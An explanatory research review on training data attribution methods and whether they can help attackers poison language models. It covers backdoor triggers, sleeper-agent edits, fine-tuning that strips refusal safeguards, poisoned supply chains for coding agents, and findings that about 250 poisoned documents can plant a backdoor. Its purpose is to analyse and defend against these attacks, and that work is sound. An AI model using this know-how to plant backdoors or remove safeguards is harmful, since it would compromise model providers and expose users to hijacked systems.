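# Training data attribution and data poisoning: can attribution tools make poisoned data more potent?

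## What are data poisoning and training data attribution?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given model behaviour. Engineers use it to find out why a model went wrong, and much of the research on it is unrelated to attacks. But both subjects concern how individual training examples affect what a model later does, so a good attribution method could in principle also help an attacker.

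### How a model learns from examples

A machine-learning model is a very long formula that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. The output depends on the formula's adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions of parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the formula and corrects the parameters slightly each time.

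Correcting them requires a measure of error, the loss. For a language model the usual loss depends on the probability *p* that the model gave to the word that actually came next in the example: loss = −ln *p*. A model that gave the right word a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on it, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that most quickly raises the loss on an example. Training steps the opposite way:

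new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that keeps each step short.

How much a training example changes a model depends on the model's state when it trains on that example. For example, a model with a single parameter might predict the same waiting time, currently 20 minutes, for every patient at a clinic. It then trains on a record of a patient who waited 30 minutes. With squared error as the loss, the loss is (20 − 30)² = 100 and the gradient is 2 × (20 − 30) = −20. At a learning rate of 0.1, the step moves the prediction from 20 to 22, and the loss on that patient drops to 64. If someone then adds a false record of a zero-minute wait, its gradient is 2 × (22 − 0) = 44, and the next step lowers the prediction to 17.6, below the original 20. A false record of 22 minutes would have changed nothing, because the model already predicted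 22.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A firm might fine-tune a general-purpose language model on a few thousand of its own customer-service conversations, which costs far less than building a model from scratch. Developers also fine-tune their models to refuse dangerous requests, so much of a model's safeguarding depends on parameters that later fine-tuning can change. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as the first, much longer round of training, but each example makes up a larger share of the data.

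### What an attacker may want

The oldest aim of data poisoning is to make a model worse overall. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. A 2008 attack on spam filters increased the number of false alarms. NIST calls this availability poisoning because it leaves the victim with a model too poor to use. Such an attack is usually easy to notice for anyone who tracks the model's accuracy, because accuracy falls.

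Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer to one or a few inputs. A poisoned malware detector might classify one particular file as safe and perform as before on everything else, so its scores on standard tests would barely change. NIST calls these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against", although researchers had tested nearly all the methods it lists on images only.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea in deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment in which Gu and colleagues digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training images, which caused specific misreadings. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase and the planted behaviour can be almost anything the model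 can do. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned conditional instruction, which is hard to find because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. Ordinary testing will miss the behaviour unless a tester happens on the trigger. More training does not reliably remove it either. Microsoft cites work by the AI company Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove existing backdoors.

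Chatbots gave attackers an aim they didn't have with spam filters, which is to weaken the model's safeguards so that it answers requests it would otherwise refuse. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment called Shadow Alignment, in which a small number of adversarial examples got past the safety training of production-scale models. It also cites Qi and colleagues, who found that even fine-tuning on harmless tasks weakened safeguards. The data that does the damage may therefore look harmless to anyone who reads it. This aim can also overlap with planting a backdoor. NIST describes backdoors whose trigger works as a universal jailbreak, which makes the model answer any request it would otherwise refuse.

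Researchers judge an attack on several measures. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. Clean performance is how well the poisoned model does on ordinary inputs, where any drop might raise suspicion. Fendley and colleagues add efficiency, which relates the attack's effect to the amount of data the attacker has to poison. Efficiency is the measure that attribution might plausibly improve. A poison set is the group of poisoned examples placed in one training dataset, and a more potent poison set achieves the same success rate with fewer examples, or a higher rate with the same number.

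Researchers in this field use some terms loosely. Fendley and colleagues note that some papers call an attack "stealthy" when its poisoned examples are hard to detect, and others when the attacker poisons only a small fraction of the data. An attack can have one of these properties without the other. For example, ten obvious poisoned examples in a million may escape a spot check but still be caught by a very simple filter.

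### Who supplies the data, and what they can see

Developers of large models collect text from many sources. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the best use of its computing budget, which is too much text for people to read. Someone who contributes to a public dataset, or owns a website that developers scrape, can therefore slip poisoned examples into the training data. Attackers can also target later stages of training, since developers may gather instructions and human ratings from large numbers of people. Such an attacker usually controls only a small fraction of the data and may not know which models will learn from it. Some attackers also don't control the labels, the "correct answers" attached to examples. For instance, a malware author can submit files to a threat-intelligence service, but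 antivirus software labels them.

A supplier has a stronger position. The supplier may sell or publish a whole fine-tuning dataset, or a finished checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's parameters. Fendley and colleagues separate the two cases. In data poisoning the victim trains the model, by the victim's own procedure, on data that the attacker has tampered with. In model poisoning the attacker controls the training and hands over the result. A checkpoint supplier may not need poisoned examples at all: Microsoft reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a network, could turn a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent". Attribution has nothing to say about a case like that, since there is no training example to blame. (Frontier AI agents, according to the same research, can spot the anomalous edits.)

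An attacker who is a customer of a fine-tuning service controls the most data but often has the least access to the model. The customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains a copy of its own model on it, and the customer can then query the new model but never holds its parameters. The victims are the provider, whose safeguards the customer wants to remove, and anyone the altered model later harms. NIST classifies this as control of the model rather than control of training data, because the customer is in effect changing the parameters. But the customer changes them through training examples, and so must choose which examples to use, just as other data poisoners do.

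These risks have moved into commercial practice along with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how attacks on the post-training supply chain can hijack coding agents. Post-training is everything that happens to a model after its first long round of training, including fine-tuning, and its supply chain is the outside datasets and checkpoints that go into it. The paper comes from Microsoft's security research group and its AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider makes someone else's computer run commands of the outsider's choosing. Coding agents often have permission to run the code they write, so a person may not get the chance to catch a bad output before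 it takes effect, as they might with a chatbot's answer.

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as the attacker's position. Security researchers distinguish between white-box, black-box and gray-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker can do little more than send questions and read the replies, sometimes with the probabilities the model gave to its words. Gray-box attacks cover the wide range in between and usually rely on a proxy model, which the attacker can inspect. The attacker does the calculations on the proxy and hopes the results carry over to the target model.

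Most attribution methods need gradients, which nobody can compute without the model's parameters. A customer who sees only the model's answers must therefore use a proxy or do without attribution. Trial runs, in which the customer fine-tunes the model on a candidate dataset and tests the result, can partly make up for the lack of attribution. Each run costs money, takes time and leaves records with the provider, but it measures the dataset's real effect, while a proxy only predicts it. By contrast, someone who poisons a public dataset cannot rerun the victim's training, but if the victim starts from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, they can inspect the same model that the victim will fine-tune.

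Fendley and colleagues observe that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the training procedure the victim will use. NIST defends such strong assumptions as a way to test a system against the worst case. This is reasonable, but it means that a success rate from such an experiment is better read as an upper bound than as a prediction of how often an attack would succeed in practice.

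### A debugging tool with two possible users

The false record's effect on the clinic model is easy to measure. When the model is retrained without the record, it predicts 22 minutes instead of 17.6, so the record lowered the prediction by 4.4 minutes. Retraining a large language model once for every example in its dataset is infeasible, so attribution methods estimate the outcome instead, most of them by comparing gradients. A developer whose model keeps giving a wrong answer can use these estimates to look for the training examples that contributed most to it, and may find a batch of mislabelled records or a page of nonsense scraped from the web.

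The best-known method is the influence function, a formula that estimates how a model would change if one training example were given more or less weight. Researchers found early on that it could be used in attacks. In its discussion of targeted poisoning, NIST mentions influence functions only once, to say that Koh and Liang showed how to use them to create poisoned examples for a model about to be fine-tuned. NIST also describes how Severi and colleagues planted backdoors in several kinds of malware classifier using explainability techniques, which are meant to show which features of an input a classifier relies on.

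So a score that ranks training examples by influence could help a defender, who would remove the top-ranked examples, or an attacker, who would keep them. The two may not benefit equally. A defender normally has the model, the full dataset and the gradients, all of which an attacker may lack. But attribution needs a known behaviour to trace. The attacker knows that behaviour from the start, whereas a defender who has never seen the backdoor triggered does not.

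The defender traces a finished model's behavior back to its training data, while the attacker has to score examples before training begins. That is harder because an example's effect depends on the current state of the model. In the clinic model, a record of 22 minutes changes a model that predicts 20 but has no effect on one that predicts 22, so a score calculated before training can become inaccurate as training proceeds. The attacker also needs a group of examples that work together, but most methods score examples one at a time, and the fifty with the highest scores may be nearly identical.

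Finding out whether attribution makes poisoned data more potent therefore takes an experiment that compares examples chosen by attribution score with the same number chosen at random from the same pool. Suppose 100 harmful examples chosen at random produce an attack success rate of 60 per cent. If 100 chosen by score produce 62 per cent, the tool has added almost nothing, even though 62 per cent looks alarming by itself. A stricter test would give random selection the same amount of computing time to use on trial runs.

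### Selecting, crafting and compressing

Attackers could use such tools for different jobs, and evidence about one job transfers poorly to the others.

Selecting means choosing existing examples without changing them. One method, gradient similarity, ranks examples by how closely their gradients align with those of a target behaviour. Another, probe ranking, uses a score computed from the model's internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A selector can do no better than the best subset of the pool, so a weak result may be due to a poor pool or a poor score.

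Crafting means altering examples or writing new ones so that they have a chosen effect on training. Influence functions can guide this, and so can gradient matching, in which the attacker adjusts examples until their gradients align with a chosen gradient. (Some papers also use "gradient matching" for ranking.) NIST credits Witches' Brew, a gradient-alignment method, with state-of-the-art results in targeted poisoning on images. Text is harder to craft because words can't be changed by imperceptible amounts, as pixel colours can, and the sentence still has to make sense to a reader.

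Compressing aims to reproduce the effect of a whole dataset with a much smaller one. The standard technique is dataset distillation, which makes a small synthetic dataset that trains a model almost as a large one would. Researchers developed it largely to save storage and computing time. It is relevant to poisoning because a poison set is also a dataset, and a defender who counts on attackers needing many examples would want to know how small that set could be. The standard for success is different here, because a distilled set only has to reproduce the original's effect, even if that effect was small.

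## How do attribution tools score training examples, and how accurate are they?

Statisticians began working on influence functions in the 1970s, mostly for small linear models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to machine learning. Most later attribution methods either approximate the influence function formula or leave part of it out.

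### The influence function, term by term

Training looks for the parameters θ₀ that make the average loss over n examples as small as possible. Write R(θ) for that average and L(z, θ) for the loss on a single example z. Now suppose that z gets a little extra weight, ε. Training then minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

and settles on slightly different parameters, θ₀ + Δ. The aim is to find Δ without training again.

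At a minimum the gradient is zero, because otherwise another step would lower the loss further. With ∇ standing for "gradient of", the new parameters therefore satisfy

∇R(θ₀ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ₀ + Δ) = 0

Since Δ is small, each gradient at the new parameters is roughly its value at the old ones plus its rate of change times Δ. The rate of change of a gradient is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. It measures curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. If H is the Hessian of the average loss and H(z) is the Hessian of the loss on z alone, the condition becomes

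∇R(θ₀) + ε ∇L(z, θ₀) + [H + ε H(z)] Δ ≈ 0

The first term vanishes, as the old parameters were already at the minimum. Koh and Liang also drop ε H(z) Δ, a product of two small quantities. That leaves

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

where H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian, does for tables of numbers what division does for single numbers. Every example starts with a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n, and adding a second copy means setting it to +1/n.

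It remains to turn a shift in the parameters into a change in behaviour, which here means the loss on some test example t:

influence of z on t = −∇L(t, θ₀) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

The dot is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. From right to left, the training gradient is the pull of z on each parameter, the inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, and the test gradient converts that change into a change in the loss on t. A negative result means that giving z more weight lowers the loss on t.

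Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data, the curvature in that direction is high, and dividing by it makes the estimated movement small. If the loss would barely rise, the estimated movement is large. To show that this matters, they recalculated the scores without the inverse Hessian for a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the training 7s actually made the model worse at recognising a given 7, but the recalculated scores made every 7 appear helpful and every 1 appear harmful.

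The derivation assumes that the loss has only one minimum and that training reached it. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which meets both conditions, Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of retraining. For a small neural network of 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86.

### Two ways to be wrong

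A small example shows where such estimates fail. A model fits a single value to the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 by minimizing mean squared error. The best prediction is the mean, 10. At that point the gradient for 30 is 2 × (10 − 30) = −40, and the Hessian is 2. Removing 30 means setting ε to −1/5, so the formula gives a shift of −4. The mean of the other four numbers is 5, so the actual shift is −5.

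The estimate is off by 1 because Koh and Liang dropped a term. Without it, their formula still includes the curvature from the number 30 after 30 has been removed from the dataset. Restoring the term lowers the curvature from 2 to 1.6 and gives exactly −5. This is an estimation error that more careful mathematics can remove. In this example, the error also shrinks as the dataset grows, because the formula divides by n where it should divide by n − 1.

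Removing two numbers at once brings in a different problem:

| Removed | Estimated shift in the mean | True shift |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −4 | −5 |
| 8 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 8 and 30, adding the single effects | −3.6 | −4.5 |
| 8 and 30 together | | −6 |

The single effects in the right-hand column are exact, but their sum is 1.5 short of the true combined effect, because the effect of removing an example depends on which other examples are in the dataset. While 30 is in the dataset, 8 is below the mean, so removing it raises the mean. Once 30 is removed, the mean is 5 and 8 is above it, so removing 8 lowers the mean by 1.

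Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, call the first kind of error precision loss and the second additivity loss. They write the strength of a set of examples as a constant, plus a term for each example, plus a term for each pair, and so on. Scores for single examples can capture only the single-example terms. A pair term is negative when two examples are redundant, so their combined effect is less than the sum of their separate effects, and positive when they complement each other. Better scoring can reduce precision loss but, by definition, not additivity loss, which matters to anyone who builds a poison set from the top-ranked examples.

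Near-copies are the clearest case of redundancy. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that deleting one of two copies will probably change nothing, even if the pair had a large effect. Both copies would then look unimportant even with perfect leave-one-out scores.

### Cheaper scores and what they give up

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, far too many to compute and invert. The simplest remedy is to leave the Hessian out and use the dot product of the two gradients. Garima and colleagues arrived at this score by another route. Their method, TracIn, follows a training run step by step and credits each change in the test loss to the example the model was training on at the time. For one step with learning rate η, the credit is approximately

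η × ∇L(t, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

and an example's score is the sum over all the steps that used it. A positive score means that the example lowered the test loss.

In the clinic model, the first training step had a gradient of −20 and a learning rate of 0.1, and it moved the prediction from 20 minutes to 22. For a test patient who waited 25 minutes, the gradient before that step is −10, so the credit, which estimates the drop in test loss, is 0.1 × 10 × 20 = 20. The actual drop is 16, from 25 to 9. On a small digit-recognition network, where each step is short, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between estimated and actual changes.

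Replaying a whole training run is impractical, so in practice TracIn adds up dot products at a few saved checkpoints, which may reduce accuracy (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The choice of checkpoints also affects the ranking. When Garima and colleagues used TracIn to look for mislabelled photographs, an early checkpoint flagged more deer and frogs and a later one flagged more trucks, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. TracIn leaves out the resistance of the other examples, but it needs only gradients, and it can score an example the model never trained on to estimate the effect it would have had.

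A dot product also grows with the length of the gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier finding that some outliers have such large gradients that the method overestimates their influence. Many researchers therefore use cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two gradients. LESS (Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses it to choose fine-tuning data, picking examples by their similarity to a small target set, according to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026). Cosine similarity can rank examples, but it cannot predict how much a model would change.

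Self-influence is the influence of a training example on its own loss. It can be calculated without choosing a target behaviour, which makes it useful for finding errors in a dataset. A mislabelled example usually has a high score because little else in the data supports its label. Garima and colleagues changed the labels of 10 per cent of the images in a standard photograph dataset and ranked all the images by self-influence. TracIn put more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images in the top fifth of the ranking, while two older methods, including influence functions restricted to the network's last layer, put fewer than half of them there. But a high score shows only that an example is unusual for the model, and many unusual examples are good.

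Other methods keep the Hessian but approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, did this for models of up to 52 billion parameters using EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC assumes that the layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs. This lets it compute the main directions of curvature from two tables of a million entries each, and it uses another million numbers for the strength of the curvature along each direction. It then adds a small constant, called damping, to every curvature value so that the inversion never divides by a number close to zero.

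EK-FAC ignores all curvature between layers. Grosse and colleagues also excluded the attention layers, which carry information between words, from their scores.

Once EK-FAC has made the Hessian manageable, computing the training gradients takes the most compute. Scoring a model's entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as training the model, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars, and a naive search would repeat this for every question. They tried first filtering for the 10,000 passages that shared the most words with the question, but such a filter misses influential passages that express similar ideas in different words. For most of their work, they scanned at least 10 million passages and used each scan for many questions. They found that influence was spread widely across passages. In the eight cases they plotted, no single passage would have raised the log-probability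 of the model's answer by as much as 1, which would multiply its probability by about 2.7. These results concern pretraining, where any one passage is a tiny part of the data.

*TRAK* (Park et al., 2023) saves computation by shrinking the gradients. It trains several models on random subsets of the data and multiplies every gradient by a table of random numbers, which shortens each gradient from perhaps a billion entries to a few thousand. This works because random projection preserves the properties of the gradients that the calculation needs, as *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) explains. TRAK then treats the network as a simple linear classifier with the shrunken gradients as its inputs, and replaces the Hessian with a small table built from all the training gradients.

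Projection reduces accuracy more than the linear approximation does. In one experiment in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the linear approximation alone kept about 75 to 80 per cent of the most influential examples. With projection added, the method picked the right top example 68 per cent of the time when it kept 1,350 dimensions, but only 26 per cent of the time when it kept 450.

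A more accurate projection needs more dimensions, and storing them for every training example takes a lot of disk space. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses each stored gradient. In each layer the projected gradient is a rectangular table, and LoRIF stores one column and one row of numbers whose product approximates it. A table of 32 by 32 then needs 64 numbers instead of 1,024. LoRIF also computes the curvature only along the directions in which the training gradients vary most. Both steps lose detail, but they make a much larger projection practical. Li and colleagues used LoRIF to score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters, and they believe this is the first reusable index of its kind at that scale.

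Reddy and colleagues simplified LoRIF further. They dropped the curvature correction because they needed only a ranking, and they calculated gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. This let them process all 939,343 examples of a public fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. The datasets that most fine-tuning customers upload would take minutes.

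Linear datamodels don't use gradients. The method in *Datamodels* (2022) trains many models on random subsets of the data and records how each one performs on a given test example. A linear regression then assigns each training example a coefficient, and the sum of the coefficients in a subset predicts the result of training on it. On a standard set of small photographs, the predictions for new subsets agreed almost perfectly with the average result of 100 real training runs. The drawback is that the method needs a large number of training runs before it can make any prediction.

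Datamodels can be accurate on random subsets even if the effects of training examples don't generally add up. Each subset contained thousands of images, so many small interactions may have cancelled out. A few dozen examples chosen because they resemble the same target are more likely to be redundant, and accuracy on random subsets is little evidence that a datamodel would predict their combined effect.

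### Scores from activations

Activations take less compute than gradients because they need only a forward pass, the calculation a model does to produce an output. Gradients also need a backward pass, which takes about twice as long as the forward pass.

The easiest way to use activations is representation similarity (Rep-Sim), which ranks training examples by how closely their activations match those of the target behaviour.

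A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. Someone first collects two groups of examples, for instance polite and rude replies, and records the model's activations on each. Fitting the probe means finding a weight for every activation, plus a constant, so that

score = (weight₁ × activation₁) + (weight₂ × activation₂) + … + constant

is high for one group and low for the other. With activations of 3 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 0.2, the score is 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. A standard formula can convert this into a probability, here about 67 per cent. A simpler variant needs no fitting: it takes the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction and measures how far each new example lies along it. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2026 method of this kind, DataShield, which uses the direction that separates compliant responses from refusals.

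Neither kind of score estimates how training on an example would change the model. A rude reply may get a high probe score even if training on it would have no effect on a model that is already rude. Probe ranking assumes that examples the model represents similarly also change it in similar ways during training, and only a training experiment can check that.

### How accurate are the scores?

The usual test of an attribution method's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the training data and measure each retrained model's loss on a test example. They also add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset to predict that loss. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes the LDS as the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, averaged over many test examples.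 A score of 1 means that the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. The test takes a lot of compute because it requires so much retraining. For example, the evaluation in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) used 100 retrained models, each trained on half the data.

Li and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. LoGRA, LoRIF's predecessor, stores its projected gradients uncompressed. The times are for answering 487 questions and leave out preparation.

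| Method | LDS | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Representation similarity | 0.010 | 341 MiB | 0.15 seconds |

Even the best of these methods is only moderately accurate. LoGRA and the plain dot product use equally large projections and differ mainly in the curvature term, so the gap between them in the table shows roughly how much the Hessian contributes. Representation similarity is close to useless on this measure. The retraining that LDS requires would have taken too much compute for Li and colleagues' largest models, so they instead checked whether one more training step on the top-ranked examples made the model's answer more likely,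 which is a much weaker test.

These modest scores are consistent with earlier criticism of influence functions. Basu, Pope and Feizi argued in 2021 that influence functions are fragile in deep networks, and Grosse and colleagues list several other studies that found them inaccurate there. In 2022, Bae and colleagues traced most of the error to the assumptions behind the derivation. These assumptions fail because a large network has many equally good parameter settings, rather than a single minimum to track, and because developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum.

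Bae and colleagues instead compared influence functions with a procedure that starts from the finished model and gives an example more weight, while penalising large moves away from the model's current parameters and outputs. Influence functions approximate the result of this procedure much better than they approximate retraining, and Grosse and colleagues validated EK-FAC against it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how language models learn grammar, accordingly interprets the scores as a model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a forecast of retraining without it. This interpretation is mathematically sound, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what a new training run will produce. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how well the procedure captures the training effects they care about.

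Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculated the influence function exactly by differentiating through every step of the training run, instead of assuming that the run ended at a minimum. They then removed random 1 per cent portions of the training data and compared the predicted losses with those of retrained models. For an image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. So influence functions can predict the effects of removing training data in deep learning, and much of the earlier failure was due to approximation.

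Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the starting parameters and data order fixed, so that runs differed only in which examples were present. An outsider who supplies data to someone else's training run knows neither the starting parameters nor the order. Averaging over many possible runs would avoid this problem, but each run takes more computation. MAGIC also requires a smooth training procedure, meaning that small changes in the weights of examples have steady effects, and many standard procedures need adjusting to meet this requirement. Its accuracy falls as more of the data is removed, and was visibly lower at 20 per cent.

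For one test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor for the image classifier. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But they need little extra time for each additional test example, while MAGIC has to repeat its whole computation.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions did poorly on most of their tasks. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, both of which MAGIC avoids. They also argued that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in what the model does. That objection remains partly open, because MAGIC's results concern the loss on test examples, which is not quite the same as behaviour. The loss on an attacker's preferred answer can drop clearly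 while the poisoned model still never gives that answer, leaving the attack success rate at zero.

### Accuracy on practical tasks

Most users want a method that finds the right examples and may not care whether it can predict a retrained model's loss. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around three such uses: choosing training data, finding toxic or unsafe examples, and tracing a factual statement to its source. No method performed best on all three.

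The results on choosing fine-tuning data are the most relevant to an attacker who wants to select examples. Jiao and colleagues used each method to pick training data for Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and tested the fine-tuned models on general knowledge, school mathematics and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Random selection scored 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6 per cent on average. LESS did no better, with 60.0, 59.5 and 64.2, although it used 11 times as much computing. A weighted form of representation similarity did best overall, with 62.4, 59.6 and 66.9. The tests covered ordinary skills that the model largely had already, and selection might matter more for a behaviour that is new to it. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a high gradient score makes an example more effective.

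Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how near the top each method ranked the unsafe ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With Llama 3.1 8B, representation similarity scored 0.989 and LESS 0.627. They then added safe examples that looked similar to the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests. Representation similarity fell to 0.585 and LESS to 0.372, because both methods had relied heavily on style. The score for WildGuard, a model built to recognise harmful text, barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817.

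Attribution did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the source documents, such as Microsoft with Google, so that a method could not succeed by matching words. On a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, LESS placed 50 per cent of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 31 per cent for a standard keyword search. But on the larger Llama 3.1 8B, representation similarity did as well as the best gradient method, at about 63 per cent.

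EK-FAC came first and representation similarity last in the LDS table, but on the unsafe examples EK-FAC trailed representation similarity on both of the smaller models Jiao and colleagues tried it on. Unsafe examples resemble one another, so a method can find them by resemblance alone, whereas predicting the outcome of retraining requires estimating cause and effect. An attacker choosing poisoned examples from a pool needs accurate causal estimates, because every example in the pool may already resemble the target. Muhamed and colleagues tested this on actual poison sets.

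Different families of attribution methods also rank training examples differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared full rankings based on gradients, activations and surface text similarity, and found low agreement between the families. The level of agreement varied by task but was stable across models. Two methods can therefore perform equally well on a practical task and still order most of the training data differently.

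*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) investigated why methods fail by fine-tuning language models on fictitious facts, so that the documents that taught the model each fact were known exactly. Adding redundant documents or distractors consistently lowered accuracy. The evidence usually sat in a small part of a document, and the standard practice of averaging scores over the whole text obscured it. Counting only the highest-scoring words or word pieces raised the share of true sources recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Attribution's poor record on language models may therefore be partly due to how researchers combine the scores.

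## How few poisoned examples are enough without careful selection?

Attribution can do little to help an attacker if a few dozen randomly chosen poisoned examples already plant a backdoor almost every time. Researchers have found that simple behaviours require few poisoned examples, but difficult ones can require very many.

An early estimate was about 100. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on a mixture of tasks and tried to make them classify any text containing a certain phrase as positive. With 100 poisoned examples among roughly 5,000, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8 per cent of negative test passages containing the phrase, on tasks it had never trained on. But Wan and colleagues chose the 100 by ranking candidates with a score derived from the gradient of a much simpler classifier, so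 the result is not a true baseline for poisoning without careful selection.

### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to measure the poison in pretraining data as a percentage. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, reports that a backdoor survived later safety training when 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data was poisoned. But developers train larger models on more data, so an attacker has to plant more text to reach the same percentage. Under the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, 0.1 per cent of the data is 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million tokens for one with 13 billion. At 1,680 tokens per document, that is about 7,000 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one.

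Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. The poison was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They chose this narrow behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

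They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. It is close to 1 for completely predictable text and very high for random tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data, which included more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model's.

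Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1 per cent of the largest.

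They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For a dataset of *n* examples, β of them poisoned, they fitted the formula

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−k), where k = 0.86^β

Each additional poisoned example reduces *k* by 14 per cent, so the size of the dataset soon has little effect. According to the formula, if the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned ones to keep the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

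One plausible reason the clean data doesn't dilute the poison is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so little in it contradicts the planted association. In influence-function terms, the other examples do little to limit parameter changes that strengthen this association. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset some dilution.

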